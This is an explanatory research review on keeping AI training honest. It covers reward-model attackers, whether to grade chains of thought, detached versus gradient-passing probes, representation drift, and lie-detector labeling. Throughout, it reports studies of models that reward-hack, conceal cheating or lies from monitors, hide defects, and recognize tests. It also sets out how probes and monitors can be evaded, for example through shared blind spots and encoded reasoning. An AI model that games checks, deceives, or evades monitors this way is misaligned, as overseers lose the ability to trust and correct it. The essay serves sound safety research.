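Repeated adversarial training failed to achieve full coverage even in Go, where it seems easy to achieve because the rules are fixed and the best programs play far better than people. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put a top program through nine rounds of training against adversaries that were learning to beat it. The final program could beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. They then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, and it won 81% of its games against the final program. It exploited a variation on a weakness that the program had already met many times and that amateurs can easily learn to defend against.

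Defenders of adversarial training can reply that a reward model doesn't have to withstand every possible attacker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes a low average error from a guarantee that holds against every prover, and developers may not need the guarantee. The reward model only has to hold up until training ends, and the policy usually trains for a limited time and under a KL penalty, unlike the Go adversary, which trained only to win.

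The coding agent illustrates how long repairing the checker might delay cheating. Suppose the repaired checker still misses one kind of cheating, which earns 0.3 more net reward than honest work, and that each update raises the log-odds of cheating over honest work by 0.3. If the policy initially cheats this way in 1% of its responses, the cheating becomes as common as honest work after about 15 updates. If it initially cheats in one response in a million, this takes about 46 updates. Making the cheating 10,000 times rarer at the start therefore only triples the delay, unless the cheating is so rare that the policy never produces it. This may help explain why Adv-RM delayed reward hacking by a factor of two or three but didn't prevent it.

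### A policy that outgrows the attacker

The attackers in Adv-RM and in Beigi and colleagues' system start from the same model as the policy, so attacker and policy are about equally capable at first. The attacker also has an advantage because it is rewarded for finding the checker's errors. Beigi and colleagues rely on this advantage when they freeze their auditor, arguing that ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the attacker did. But a policy that trains for much longer may gain abilities the attacker never had, and may then go wrong in ways the attacker couldn't have revealed.

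One response is to put more compute into the attacker. Juneja and colleagues found that enlarging their generator from 8 to 13 billion parameters helped more than enlarging the reward model by the same amount. Developers could also pause the policy's training, attack the checker with a copy of the current policy, and repair the checker again. Based on Adv-RM's compute use, each pause would require about as much compute as an ordinary RLHF run.

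Enlarging the checker may help less than expected. In the prover–verifier experiments, verifiers trained with about 0.1% to 1.6% of the prover's compute worked well. Much smaller verifiers made training unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover stopped becoming more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

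Training against a stronger attacker also requires a way to recognize when it has fooled the checker. In school mathematics, a program can do this by comparing answers. If neither a person nor another reward model can tell that the attacker's response is bad, the response will seem to deserve its high score, and nobody will correct the checker.

### Learning to recognize the attack

When developers train the policy itself to withstand attacks, it may learn to recognize when it is under attack. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a 2024 study of "sleeper agents" in which adversarial training sometimes made models better at hiding unsafe behavior instead of removing it. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* also warns that poorly configured adversarial training can entrench behavior that a hidden trigger sets off.

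Discarding the attacker avoids this danger because developers train only the checker, not the policy, on its attacks. But the checker can make a similar mistake by learning to recognize the attacker's style instead of its errors. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this happened when they tried a different reward for the prover. The sneaky and helpful roles seemed to settle into different styles, which let the verifier separate them easily, and later verifiers did not become consistently harder to fool. Adv-RM runs the same risk because its training pairs always label the attacker's response as worse. Developers can check for this by training a new attacker with a different reward, as Kirchner and colleagues did for their main method.

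### When to discard the attacker

The best reason to keep the attacker separate from the policy is that a model trained to exploit a checker may learn other bad behavior too. When Beigi and colleagues trained a Llama-2-7B model only to game coding tests, its sycophancy rose from 36% to 59%, although the training didn't reward sycophancy. In the prover–verifier games, the helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky one. Developers who need a model to practice deception or cheating should therefore not release that model or continue training it as the policy.

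Co-training is more suitable when fooling the checker means doing what developers want. The chord-playing model could fool its discriminator only by playing more like the composed music, and its other rewards kept it in tune with the melody. Its discriminator could also adapt as the policy produced new kinds of output, which a checker repaired in advance can't do. For properties such as honesty, where developers fear a convincing imitation, it is safer to use an attacker to find the checker's flaws and then discard it, provided some independent source can confirm what the attacker finds.

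Discarding the attacker also removes the usual objection to the direct gradient. Developers could let the gradient flow from a probe into a copy of the policy, see where the probe fails, and delete the copy. But training would change the copy's activations, so a probe repaired on the copy might not work on the policy. Beigi and colleagues' auditor avoids this problem because it reads the activations of a frozen reward model, and the hacker and the policy can influence those activations only through the text they write.

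## The case for and against grading the chain of thought

People can read a model's chain of thought without special tools. If a coding agent writes that it can't find the bug and will return the expected values instead, a CoT monitor can catch this without access to the model's activations. But the model generates its reasoning word by word, just as it generates its answer, so RL can change the reasoning as readily as the answer.

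A CoT monitor is always detached, because sampled words block the direct gradient. This protects the reasoning less than it might seem to. Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning, o the final output and m(z) the monitor's score. The policy writes z and then o, so the reward-only term becomes

(r(o) − λ·m(z)) · [ ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(o | x, z) ]

The first gradient in the brackets changes the reasoning, and the second changes the output that follows it. If λ is positive, training favors reasoning that scores low on the monitor. Much of z can often change while o stays the same, so training may lower the monitor's score without changing the policy's behavior. Activations can also change without changing the output, but training needs a direct gradient to exploit this, whereas the reward-only term is enough for reasoning.

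Setting λ to zero still leaves some pressure on the reasoning. The reward r(o) multiplies both gradients, so training reinforces whatever reasoning comes before a well-rewarded output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists other indirect sources of pressure. For example, human raters who see the reasoning may prefer answers whose reasoning reads well, and a reward model trained on their ratings will pass that preference on. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that grading outputs alone can also make the reasoning look safer. Developers can choose not to reward or penalize reasoning for its content, but training will still influence it.

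### Why developers leave reasoning ungraded

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons to expect useful information in ungraded reasoning. The first is that models have to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model computes a word. The model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down and reading it again, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text. Models tend to use words in their ordinary senses because they learned from human writing. The second reason is that models often think out loud even when they don't need to, though the paper describes this habit as less reliable.

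OpenAI compares the chain of thought to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes. Ordinary RL rewards reasoning only for leading to a good answer, so an intention that would lower the model's reward if it appeared in the output can still appear in the reasoning. If the reasoning is graded too, revealing the intention there would also lower the reward.

In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI calls direct grading one of the clearest risks to monitorability and describes its policy against the practice. It bases this policy on Baker and colleagues' 2025 experiments, in which strong pressure on reasoning produced obfuscation. OpenAI kept the policy after discovering that it had accidentally graded reasoning while training several released models, a mistake that Redwood Research has also documented at Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum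 likewise advises that, all else equal, developers should not train reasoning to "look nice".

OpenAI's policy applies to RL, but other training can still shape the reasoning. In deliberative alignment, an OpenAI safety method, developers fine-tune a model on reasoning and answers that a copy of it wrote after being told to consider safety rules. A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* who had seen versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training reported that their reasoning lacked the extreme repetition of odd words seen later, but acknowledged that this didn't prove fine-tuning had to harm legibility. The essay's author thinks deliberative alignment is probably fine, because it teaches reasoning and answers that follow the same rules.

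The case against grading depends on the assumption that reasoning stays informative if developers leave it alone. OpenAI measured monitorability over two of its frontier RL runs and found that it rose early and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also found early gains, but they depended strongly on the training data.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found a less encouraging result with small models. In one task, a flawed grading program for hard mathematics problems accepted any negative number. In another, the models translated theorems into the formal language Lean and were rewarded for any translation that compiled, even a meaningless one. With no reward for the reasoning, the models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw,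 and the CoT monitor's accuracy fell sharply.

These results may be compatible with OpenAI's. Answering with a negative number takes no reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write out a plan. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the system prompt for the mathematics problems hinted at the loophole. Leaving reasoning ungraded probably works best when misbehavior is difficult enough to need planning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* considers it likely that many of the most severe risks need such planning, but leaves the question open. The paper also allows an exception to its own advice: developers might reasonably grade reasoning if doing so made a model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable.

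### The monitorability tax

Keeping reasoning readable can reduce performance or cost more money, which researchers call the monitorability tax. OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes and found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing for each answer, or is slightly less capable if the developer holds computing constant. OpenAI trained each model only once and ignored the time users spend waiting, so the results are better evidence that this tradeoff exists than of its size.

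Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. On 198 difficult science questions, its average reasoning shrank from 1,221 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 316, and its accuracy stayed at about 45%. But when another model judged how much the reasoning included of what a reader would need to reproduce the answer, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.74. A company that kept the fuller reasoning would pay for almost four times as many reasoning tokens with no gain in accuracy.

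The tax on readable reasoning could become much larger if models stop reasoning in words. Some experimental designs reason in vectors of numbers, called neuralese, and might perform as well at lower cost. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a coordination problem in which everyone might benefit if all developers kept reasoning readable, but each may fear that competitors will not. Whether voluntary agreements would be enough depends on how the cost to developers compares with the benefit to society. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by one of the report's authors, calls for technical researchers to find out how large the efficiency gains from neuralese would be and to make readable reasoning cheaper.

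### Would several good monitors make grading safe?

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests training against a diverse set of checkers, in the hope that satisfying all of them dishonestly would be harder to learn than behaving well. The essay cites a comment by Josh Levy on OpenAI's 2025 experiments, in which the monitor saw the agent's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits. OpenAI had limited the monitor this way to isolate the effect of pressure on reasoning. Levy suggested that honest work might have been the easier thing to learn if the monitor had seen everything. The essay also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model was trained against two monitors at once, one that read only its outputs and one that also read its reasoning. The model failed to learn to use its reasoning for undetected sabotage.

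This argument holds only if the monitors don't share blind spots that the policy can find. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of the coding agent's cheating, and their mistakes are unrelated, so both miss 1%. An honest fix earns a reward of 0.6, and cheating earns 1.0, minus 1 if either monitor flags it. If the misses are random, any given way of cheating earns 0.01 on average, far less than an honest fix. But if the 1% that both monitors miss is always a particular kind of cheating, that kind earns 1.0 every time, and training will favor it whenever the policy produces it. The combined miss rate is 1% in both cases, so developers also need to know whether the misses follow a pattern.

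*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a way to judge, before training, whether a reward is likely to make the chain of thought harder to monitor. It divides the reward into one part for the output and one for the reasoning. The two conflict if the reasoning reward penalizes reasoning that helps the model earn the output reward. In the accompanying paper's experiments, conflicting rewards reduced monitorability and were difficult to optimize. The paper predicts that unrelated rewards will leave monitorability unchanged and that rewards favoring the same reasoning will improve it.

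On this account, rewarding the coding agent for clear English is fairly safe, because writing clearly rarely makes it pass fewer tests. Penalizing plans to special-case the tests is risky if special-casing increases the output reward. If engineers fix the tests so that it doesn't, the penalty no longer conflicts with that reward. Developers therefore need to know which loopholes an environment contains before they can tell whether a penalty is safe, but they often run a CoT monitor to find loopholes they don't know about.

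Kokotajlo made a similar distinction in his commentary on OpenAI's experiments. He considers it fairly safe to reward only the process or only the outcome, but opposes mixing them. He expects models trained only on process to be less capable, so companies have a commercial reason to mix the two.

### Does ungraded reasoning split a model's character?

Another argument for shaping reasoning concerns character training, which teaches a model stable values and a consistent personality. The blogger nostalgebraist observed that the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models tends to read as though the assistant wrote it. OpenAI's models often reason more like a dispassionate planner working out what the assistant should say. *If character consistency between CoT and output blocks matters for character robustness* considers what this difference might do during training.

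If a model helps someone after reasoning as a character who wants to help, rewarding the answer may strengthen that motive. But if it helps after predicting what a helpful assistant would say, the reward may only improve its predictions. A company that relies on character training might therefore want the same character in the reasoning and the answer. The post's author sees no way to ensure this except by training the reasoning, and predicts that companies will have an incentive to do so, but doesn't recommend it.

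OpenAI staff replied that their models' character is fairly robust even with the detached planner. The author answered that Claude's character seems more robust and that future models will need to be more robust than either, but acknowledged in the post that Anthropic may just be better at character training. A fairer test would give two copies of one model the same character training, vary only the voice of the reasoning, and then put both under pressure to abandon their values.

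Even if a consistent voice helps, training it directly might teach a model to write in that voice without having the motives behind it. The post mentions the alternative of training character only on answers and seeing whether it spreads to the reasoning. Reasoning in character would be some evidence that the training had worked, because nobody had trained the reasoning directly. But the author thinks OpenAI is probably doing something like this already, and its models show little sign of the character spreading.

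### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the output that follows, whether the content is good or bad. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Let Y be some property of the output, such as whether the code special-cases the tests. The best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning can be more accurate than the best one that reads only the prompt, but by no more than √(2·I(Y;Z|X)). Here I(Y;Z|X) is the information that the reasoning Z gives about Y once the prompt X is known. If this is 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), reading the reasoning can add at most 20 percentage points of accuracy. The information that reasoning gives about the whole output O splits into two parts:

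I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

The last term covers everything about the output other than Y. If the agent's reasoning revealed only the variable names in its output, the total would be positive, but a monitor looking for cheating would learn nothing. Raising the total therefore doesn't guarantee better monitoring. But developers can estimate the total without labels or a monitor, and without deciding in advance which misbehavior to look for.

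The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and each response gets the score

log π(o | x, z) − log( average of π(o | x, z′) over all 16 chains of thought z′ )

Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15 chains of thought. The average is about 0.097, so the score is about 2.1. If the output is equally likely after all 16, the score is zero. A model that would answer −50 whatever it had written therefore scores zero, even if it writes a page of plausible algebra. The researchers divide the score by the output's length, scale it, cap it and add it to the reward.

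They first tested whether this could prevent obfuscation in policies also rewarded for satisfying a CoT monitor. The policy unlearned cheating on simple programming problems, never started cheating on the mathematics problems, and cheated less, but still noticeably, on the Lean task. This makes sense because the policy loses the monitor's reward if it plans its cheating openly and the information reward if its reasoning doesn't reveal the cheating. On the programming and mathematics problems, the monitor was about as accurate as when training used correct labels to reward reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict.

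### Repairing three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues then used the reward by itself to repair three model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. The training objective was

maximize E[ information reward ] − β·D( π(o | x, z) ‖ π₀(o | x, z) )

where π₀ is the damaged model and D is a divergence that plays the same role as a KL penalty. It discourages the policy from changing the output it would give after any particular piece of reasoning.

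One damaged model was the version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to reason briefly.

| Version | Mean reasoning length | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,221 tokens | 0.89 | 45% |
| Trained for brevity | 316 tokens | 0.74 | 46% |
| Repaired, β = 0.05 | 448 tokens | 0.81 | 47% |
| Repaired, β = 0.01 | 886 tokens | 0.86 | 46% |

The weaker penalty recovered 0.12 of the 0.15 lost in coverage. The first 0.07 required 132 extra tokens per answer and the next 0.05 required another 438, so the monitorability tax appears to rise steeply as the reasoning becomes more complete. Each coverage score has a standard error of 0.02, which leaves the exact rates uncertain.

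Another was a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to cheat on programming problems without its monitor noticing. The repair brought the monitor's accuracy back to its pre-RL level of about 79%, and the model cheated less than it had before RL.

The remaining model was a customer-support agent that had learned to conceal product defects and leave them out of its reasoning, after training on documents describing a fictional company's policies. Before repair, it denied the defect in 75.7% of cases, and a monitor reading its reasoning judged its honesty correctly 72.8% of the time. After 200 steps of repair, it disclosed the defect every time and the monitor was always right.

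That last result doesn't show whether the monitor would now catch a lie, because the repaired agent never lied. A monitor that called every answer honest would also have scored 100%. The repair is still valuable because it made the agent honest. The programming result has a milder version of this problem, because the model also cheated less. A better measure there would be the share of the remaining cheating that the monitor caught.

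### What the information reward could distort

The information reward puts pressure on the reasoning. It breaks Mowshowitz's rule and seems to fall under OpenAI's policy too, since OpenAI is concerned about any reward signal that evaluates the chain of thought itself. But it doesn't favor reasoning that looks innocent. An agent that plainly states a plan to cheat and then cheats can score as well as one that plans an honest fix. A monitor for cheating therefore remains much closer to a held-out check than it would if training had used its verdicts.

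The reward has a different weakness because the policy acts as its own checker. The policy's probabilities are used to measure how informative the reasoning is, and they change as it trains. Reasoning in a private code would score as well as plain English if the policy could read it. Anwar and colleagues found anecdotal signs of such encoded reasoning in another experiment, though they note that current models are poor at it. They suggest having an outside model estimate the information instead, which would bring back a separate checker but still require no labels.

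They also found that policies could exploit flaws in the estimate, which made training unstable unless they chose the penalty carefully. The formula also gives every attempt a score of zero if all 16 end in the same output, however clear the reasoning. The policy can therefore score higher by varying its outputs, which is undesirable when a question has one right answer. The accuracy scores in the table show no sign of such harm.

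The repair can also change what a model does. The penalty holds the output steady only for a given piece of reasoning, so the model can reason differently and reach different outputs without being penalized. When Anwar and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-32B, its compliance with harmful or deceptive requests fell from 34% to between 5% and 12%, although refusal was not part of the reward. They tentatively suggest that training made the model's answers consistent with safety-related reasoning it could already do. Developers would probably welcome this change, but they couldn't rely on the method to produce only changes they want.

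Finally, the theory covers only properties of the output. If the coding agent fixes a bug honestly because it suspects it is being tested, its code may be the same as if it had no such suspicion, and the reward gives it no particular reason to mention the suspicion. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, the rate at which the reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with the strongest penalty but fell to 7.2% with the weakest, though each result comes from a single training run. The researchers couldn't tell from probes whether the model had become better at recognizing tests or only more willing to mention them, because training had also shifted the activations that the probes read.

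## Whether blocking the gradient prevents concealment

A CoT monitor's gradient can't reach the policy through sampled words, but with a probe on the policy's activations, developers have to choose whether to let the gradient through. People who favor detached probes claim that reward-only pressure changes which texts a policy is likely to write, but never teaches it to write the same text with different activations. If they are right, the policy can conceal misbehavior only by changing what it writes, which a person or another model might notice. If they are wrong, the policy could continue the same misbehavior in the same words while the probe's score falls.

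### What the mathematics rules out

The claim rests on a symmetry in language models. Each layer of a transformer reads a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own results to it. Suppose an engineer rotates everything that the layers write to the stream, and has every layer undo the rotation when it reads. The later calculations don't change, so the model gives every text the same probability as before. A probe that reads the stream directly doesn't undo the rotation. If the probe reads only the first of two numbers, a quarter turn that changes (0.9, 0.1) into (−0.1, 0.9) lowers its reading from 0.9 to −0.1.

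The reward-only term changes the weights only through ∇log π(y). A weight change that rotates the stream leaves log π(y) the same for every response, so ∇log π(y) has no component in that direction. No pattern of rewards can therefore push the weights that way, even if the rotated model would earn more reward. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's update separately, so they may rotate the stream slightly, but not systematically toward lower probe scores. The direct gradient does have a component along the rotation, because rotating the stream changes the probe's score.

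But the argument covers only changes that leave every text's probability unchanged, and most changes to a network's weights affect both text and activations. Suppose the log-odds that the coding agent cheats are a + b, where a and b are internal quantities and a probe reads only a. Honest work has a probe score of 0 and gets a reward of 0.6. Cheating has a probe score of 1/(1 + e^−a) and gets a reward of 1 minus that score. At the start, a is 2 and b is −2, so the agent cheats half the time.

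Lowering a and raising b by the same amount would hide the cheating without making it rarer. Reward-only pressure can't do this, because a and b affect the text equally and so receive equal updates. The results below are for training that continues until nothing more changes.

| Use of the probe | How often the agent cheats | Probe score when it cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.88 |
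| Reward only, reading the policy's activations | 0.8% | 0.40 |
| Reward only, reading a frozen copy | approaches 0% | 0.88 |
| Reward plus direct gradient | approaches 100% | approaches 0 |

The direct gradient pushes *a* down further than *b*. Cheating drops to a few percent at first, but it comes back once its probe score is low enough, and then becomes the dominant behavior.

Reward-only pressure makes cheating rare, but it also lowers the probe's score for the same cheating response from 0.88 to 0.40, because making cheating less likely meant lowering a, which the probe reads. The claim that blocking the gradient prevents concealment is therefore too strong as usually stated. Reward-only pressure doesn't reward a policy for changing its activations while keeping its text the same, but it can still have that effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*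 (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) derives the same two terms of the gradient and warns that "detachment does not freeze the reader", since the activations keep changing as the policy trains.

### Can selection reach the same result?

A critic of detached probes argued in a forum post that moving the probe's score from the loss to the reward only slows the same failure. Researchers use RL when they have no usable gradient, and it still works. If the policy happens to produce a lie that earns reward and that the probe misses, training will reinforce it. Slower training also takes longer to remove the lies the probe does catch, which gives the policy more time to explore.

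The critic imagined a probe so good that only one response in 10,000 is a lie it misses. The critic argued that anyone who thinks such lies are too rare for RL to find must also think that if a model makes new mathematical discoveries on its first attempt after RL, it could have made them within 10,000 attempts before RL. The critic also complained that the experiments supporting detached probes had used very little RL.

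Even a fairly small run would probably produce such lies. With 256 responses per step for 400 steps, the policy produces 102,400 responses, including about ten of these lies. Many RL methods also measure how far each response's reward is from the mean for the same prompt, then divide by the standard deviation of those rewards. If one response in a group of 16 earns slightly more than the other 15, which all earn the same, its reward is nearly four standard deviations above the mean, however small the difference.

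One reply to the post was that RL optimizes the policy's behavior and affects its internal representations only indirectly, which leads to different failures. Another gave the rotation argument. The critic answered that a language model reads its own earlier words as it writes, so its activations both cause its actions and result from them. But the critic accepted that gradient descent and RL can produce very different results.

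The critic is right about selection, which is consistent with the rotation argument. But selection during RL amplifies text that the probe was already scoring wrongly, and a frozen copy would give that text the same low score. The critic's argument doesn't show that a policy will learn to hide text that the probe used to catch.

Both sides relied mainly on examples and analogies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a quantitative framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, partly because qualitative arguments still dominate discussions like this one.

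### Representation drift

Activations can also change when no probe affects the reward. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models on programming tasks with a visible test case. A length penalty made it best to hardcode the expected answer. Before training, deception probes built from other kinds of data had an AUROC of about 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance.) After ordinary RL, it was between 0.38 and 0.66.

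The models had also become more willing to say that hardcoding answers was acceptable. They may have stopped representing it as deceptive, which would explain why general deception probes no longer detected it. A new probe trained on the task still detected the hardcoding perfectly. So developers can't assume that a probe will keep working just because they never trained against it.

Adding a probe penalty didn't increase the drift in these experiments. For all four models studied, policies trained with a strong enough KL penalty and detector penalty were honest and passed the tests as often as policies trained with no incentive to cheat.

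Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a reward-only penalty can itself cause drift. They used Qwen3-4B and the same test-overwriting loophole as the earlier experiment in which a probe penalty stopped reward hacking in all three runs. This time they did ten runs of 400 steps with a probe trained on data from outside the task, and most ended in reward hacking.

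Drift was measured as the difference between the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1, for the same text on the trained model and on the original model. In every run with a probe penalty, hacking first spread through responses that the probe already scored low on the original model's activations. The scores on the trained model's own activations fell too, but only after hacking had become common. On average, the same text scored 0.24 lower on the trained model than on the original.

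Wong and colleagues also tried screening out flagged responses instead of penalizing them. Some of these runs still ended in reward hacking, but there was no drift, which suggests that the penalty, rather than the hacking, caused the drift. However, screening leaves mostly responses that the probe already scores low, so their scores have little room to fall.

The researchers also tested a probe trained on hacking from three earlier runs. When they repeated those three runs with a penalty based on this probe, they found neither hacking nor drift. In seven other runs that used the same problems in a different order, the penalty still suppressed hacking, but scores drifted down by 0.32. The example with a and b shows how a penalty could shift activations while making cheating rarer, but it doesn't explain why there was no drift when the original runs were repeated.

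Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but tended to come with more drift. With the heaviest penalty, which was scaled to the probe's score, 40% of runs broke down, leaving a model that gave only wrong answers. This complicates the advice to raise the detector penalty, at least when the probe reads the policy's own activations.

Fel and colleagues at Goodfire compared training with and without the direct gradient. In an RL experiment on reward hacking, letting the gradient through made the original probe much worse at detecting hacking, even though hacking had decreased. A new linear probe restored detection. Across their experiments, the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score.

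The effect of the direct gradient was clearer in an image classifier that Fel and colleagues penalized for using the background of a photograph to identify a bird. When the penalty always applied to the same direction in the activations, training moved the information about the background to another direction. The effect was smaller in a language model that they penalized for letting sycophancy influence its preferences, where the original detector's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931.

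A monitor can also remain effective after the model has been trained a good deal further. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built an internal monitor on an early version of a coding model without using any examples of the model's own reward hacking. RL later made hacking more common, and the unchanged monitor still detected it.

These results support blocking the gradient to reduce damage to a probe, but they don't show that it always prevents damage. The clearest disagreement is about whether a reward-only penalty adds to the drift that RL causes anyway. Taufeeque and colleagues found no added drift, while Wong and colleagues found drift under a penalty and none under screening. The two projects used different tasks and probes, so both results could be right.

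### A lie detector that only affects the labels

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested an even less direct route from the detector to the policy. The detector influenced the labels used to train a reward model, and the policy then trained on the reward model's scores.

They created about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question about them, and a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is no. They trained the detector, a simple classifier on the middle-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B, on 5% of the examples.

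Simulated labelers then chose between the two answers in the remaining examples. Cheap labelers tended to prefer the lie, but when the detector flagged it, an expensive labeler checked it and usually chose the truthful answer. To model this, Cundy and Gleave assigned a value of 1 to a truthful answer, 2 to an undetected lie and −1 to a detected lie.

If the detector catches a share t of all lies, then a policy that lies without regard to the detector earns an average of

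2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

A policy that lies indiscriminately earns less on average than the 1 it would earn for telling the truth whenever t, the share of lies the detector catches, is above one third. A detector that catches 57% of lies should therefore make indiscriminate lying worse for the policy than telling the truth. But a policy can do better if it learns which lies the detector misses.

| Training | Share of lies the detector caught in labeling | Share of the policy's answers that were lies |
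|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | | 22% |
| RL (GRPO) | 57% | 93% |
| RL (GRPO) | 95% | 8% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 82% | 15% |

If the policy had lied indiscriminately with the 57% detector, the average value of a lie would have been only 0.29, but almost all its answers scored below the detector's threshold. RL policies generally lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, and became mostly honest when it caught more than 90%.

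The training algorithm also made a large difference. GRPO is on-policy, meaning the policy learns from its own new answers. Here the policy wrote eight answers to each question and learned which ones the reward model preferred. DPO trains directly on the fixed pairs of labeled answers, so the policy can't try out new lies. With DPO, the policy's rate of lying stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. It rose gradually as the detector got worse, rather than jumping suddenly as it did with GRPO.

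Cundy and Gleave then varied the KL penalty for each detector. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty weight was below 0.05, and the rate of lying fell toward zero as the weight increased. With a detector that caught 91%, the penalty mattered much less. The penalty made no significant difference to DPO.

No gradient passed from the detector to the policy, and the detector always read activations from a frozen copy of the original model. The concealment therefore had to be in the text, as defenders of detached probes would predict, but it still affected nearly every answer. Blocking the gradient and freezing the copy prevent one kind of failure, but they do not rule out concealment in the text.

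Many of the deceptive policy's lies scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers, so developers could have caught them by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

### Conditions under which honesty wins

The experiments point to some conditions that make honesty more likely, though the evidence for them varies.

Training should make it easy for the model to find an honest way of earning high reward. Goodfire's success in training Gemma to retract doubtful claims suggests this, since Gemma could already retract claims, but that project didn't vary how easy honesty was. Wong and colleagues came closer to testing it by adding easier programming problems. Without a monitor, all their runs on the hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest set. Hacking was also less common on easier problems when a probe or a language-model judge supplied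 a penalty. Doubling the length of the runs on the easiest set made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

The rewards help explain why. In the earlier experiment with this loophole, a hack was worth 0.8 on average when 10% of the monitor's verdicts were wrong and the penalty was 3. Wong and colleagues calculate that an honest attempt is worth about 1.25 under such a monitor if the policy solves 35% of the problems. On the same assumptions, an honest attempt is worth about 1.7 at 49%, the model's starting rate on the easiest set, but only 0.8 at 20%, its starting rate on the hard set. With the same penalty, honesty can therefore have a higher average reward than hacking on easy problems but only an equal one on hard problems.

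Cundy and Gleave tested the effect of detector accuracy by varying the share of lies their detector caught while keeping everything else fixed. But accuracy alone can be misleading. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These did as well as or better than real probes and judges with equal or higher accuracy, because a policy can't learn to exploit random mistakes.

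False alarms can also affect how often a model lies. In a preliminary version of the lie-detector experiment, flagged answers received the penalty without anyone checking them. As in the later version, lying fell as the detector caught more lies, but it rose once the detector caught more than 90% of them and false alarms were frequent. Cundy and Gleave suspect that the false alarms gave the reward model more information about how the detector worked.

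In the main experiment, the reward model's limitations may have kept the policy from learning to deceive. When the detector caught most lies, the reward model was trained on few undetected ones and had trouble distinguishing them from other responses. With a more capable reward model, the policy became deceptive over a wider range of detector accuracy. Developers who use a detector's score directly as the reward would not have this protection, so they may need a better detector than these results suggest. Nobody has tested this in the same setting.

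The remaining condition is that the policy stays close to where it started, provided it started out fairly honest. Experiments with KL penalties by Taufeeque and colleagues support this, as do those in the lie-detector study. We can only guess whether it would work for today's largest models. Cundy and Gleave point out that lie detectors are more accurate on larger models, but that these models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. They also doubt that a strong KL penalty is practical at that scale, because developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker penalties.

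## Whether pressure on final outputs changes the reasoning anyway

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, by Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), shows that a penalty on a model's outputs can change its reasoning even when no checker reads that reasoning. The rule of grading outputs and never reasoning assumes that this doesn't happen. The effect is called spillover, and it happens in two ways.

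### How a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

Suppose the coding agent reasons, then writes some code and a short summary for the user. The tests give the output o a reward r(o). A checker that sees only the output subtracts a penalty c(o) if the summary mentions special-casing the tests. If zᵢ is a token of the reasoning and oⱼ is a token of the output, the update is

∇J = E[ (r(o) − c(o)) · ( Σᵢ ∇log π(zᵢ | text before it) + Σⱼ ∇log π(oⱼ | text before it) ) ]

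The net reward also multiplies the gradients of the reasoning tokens, so training makes a chain of thought less likely if penalized outputs tend to follow it. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover.

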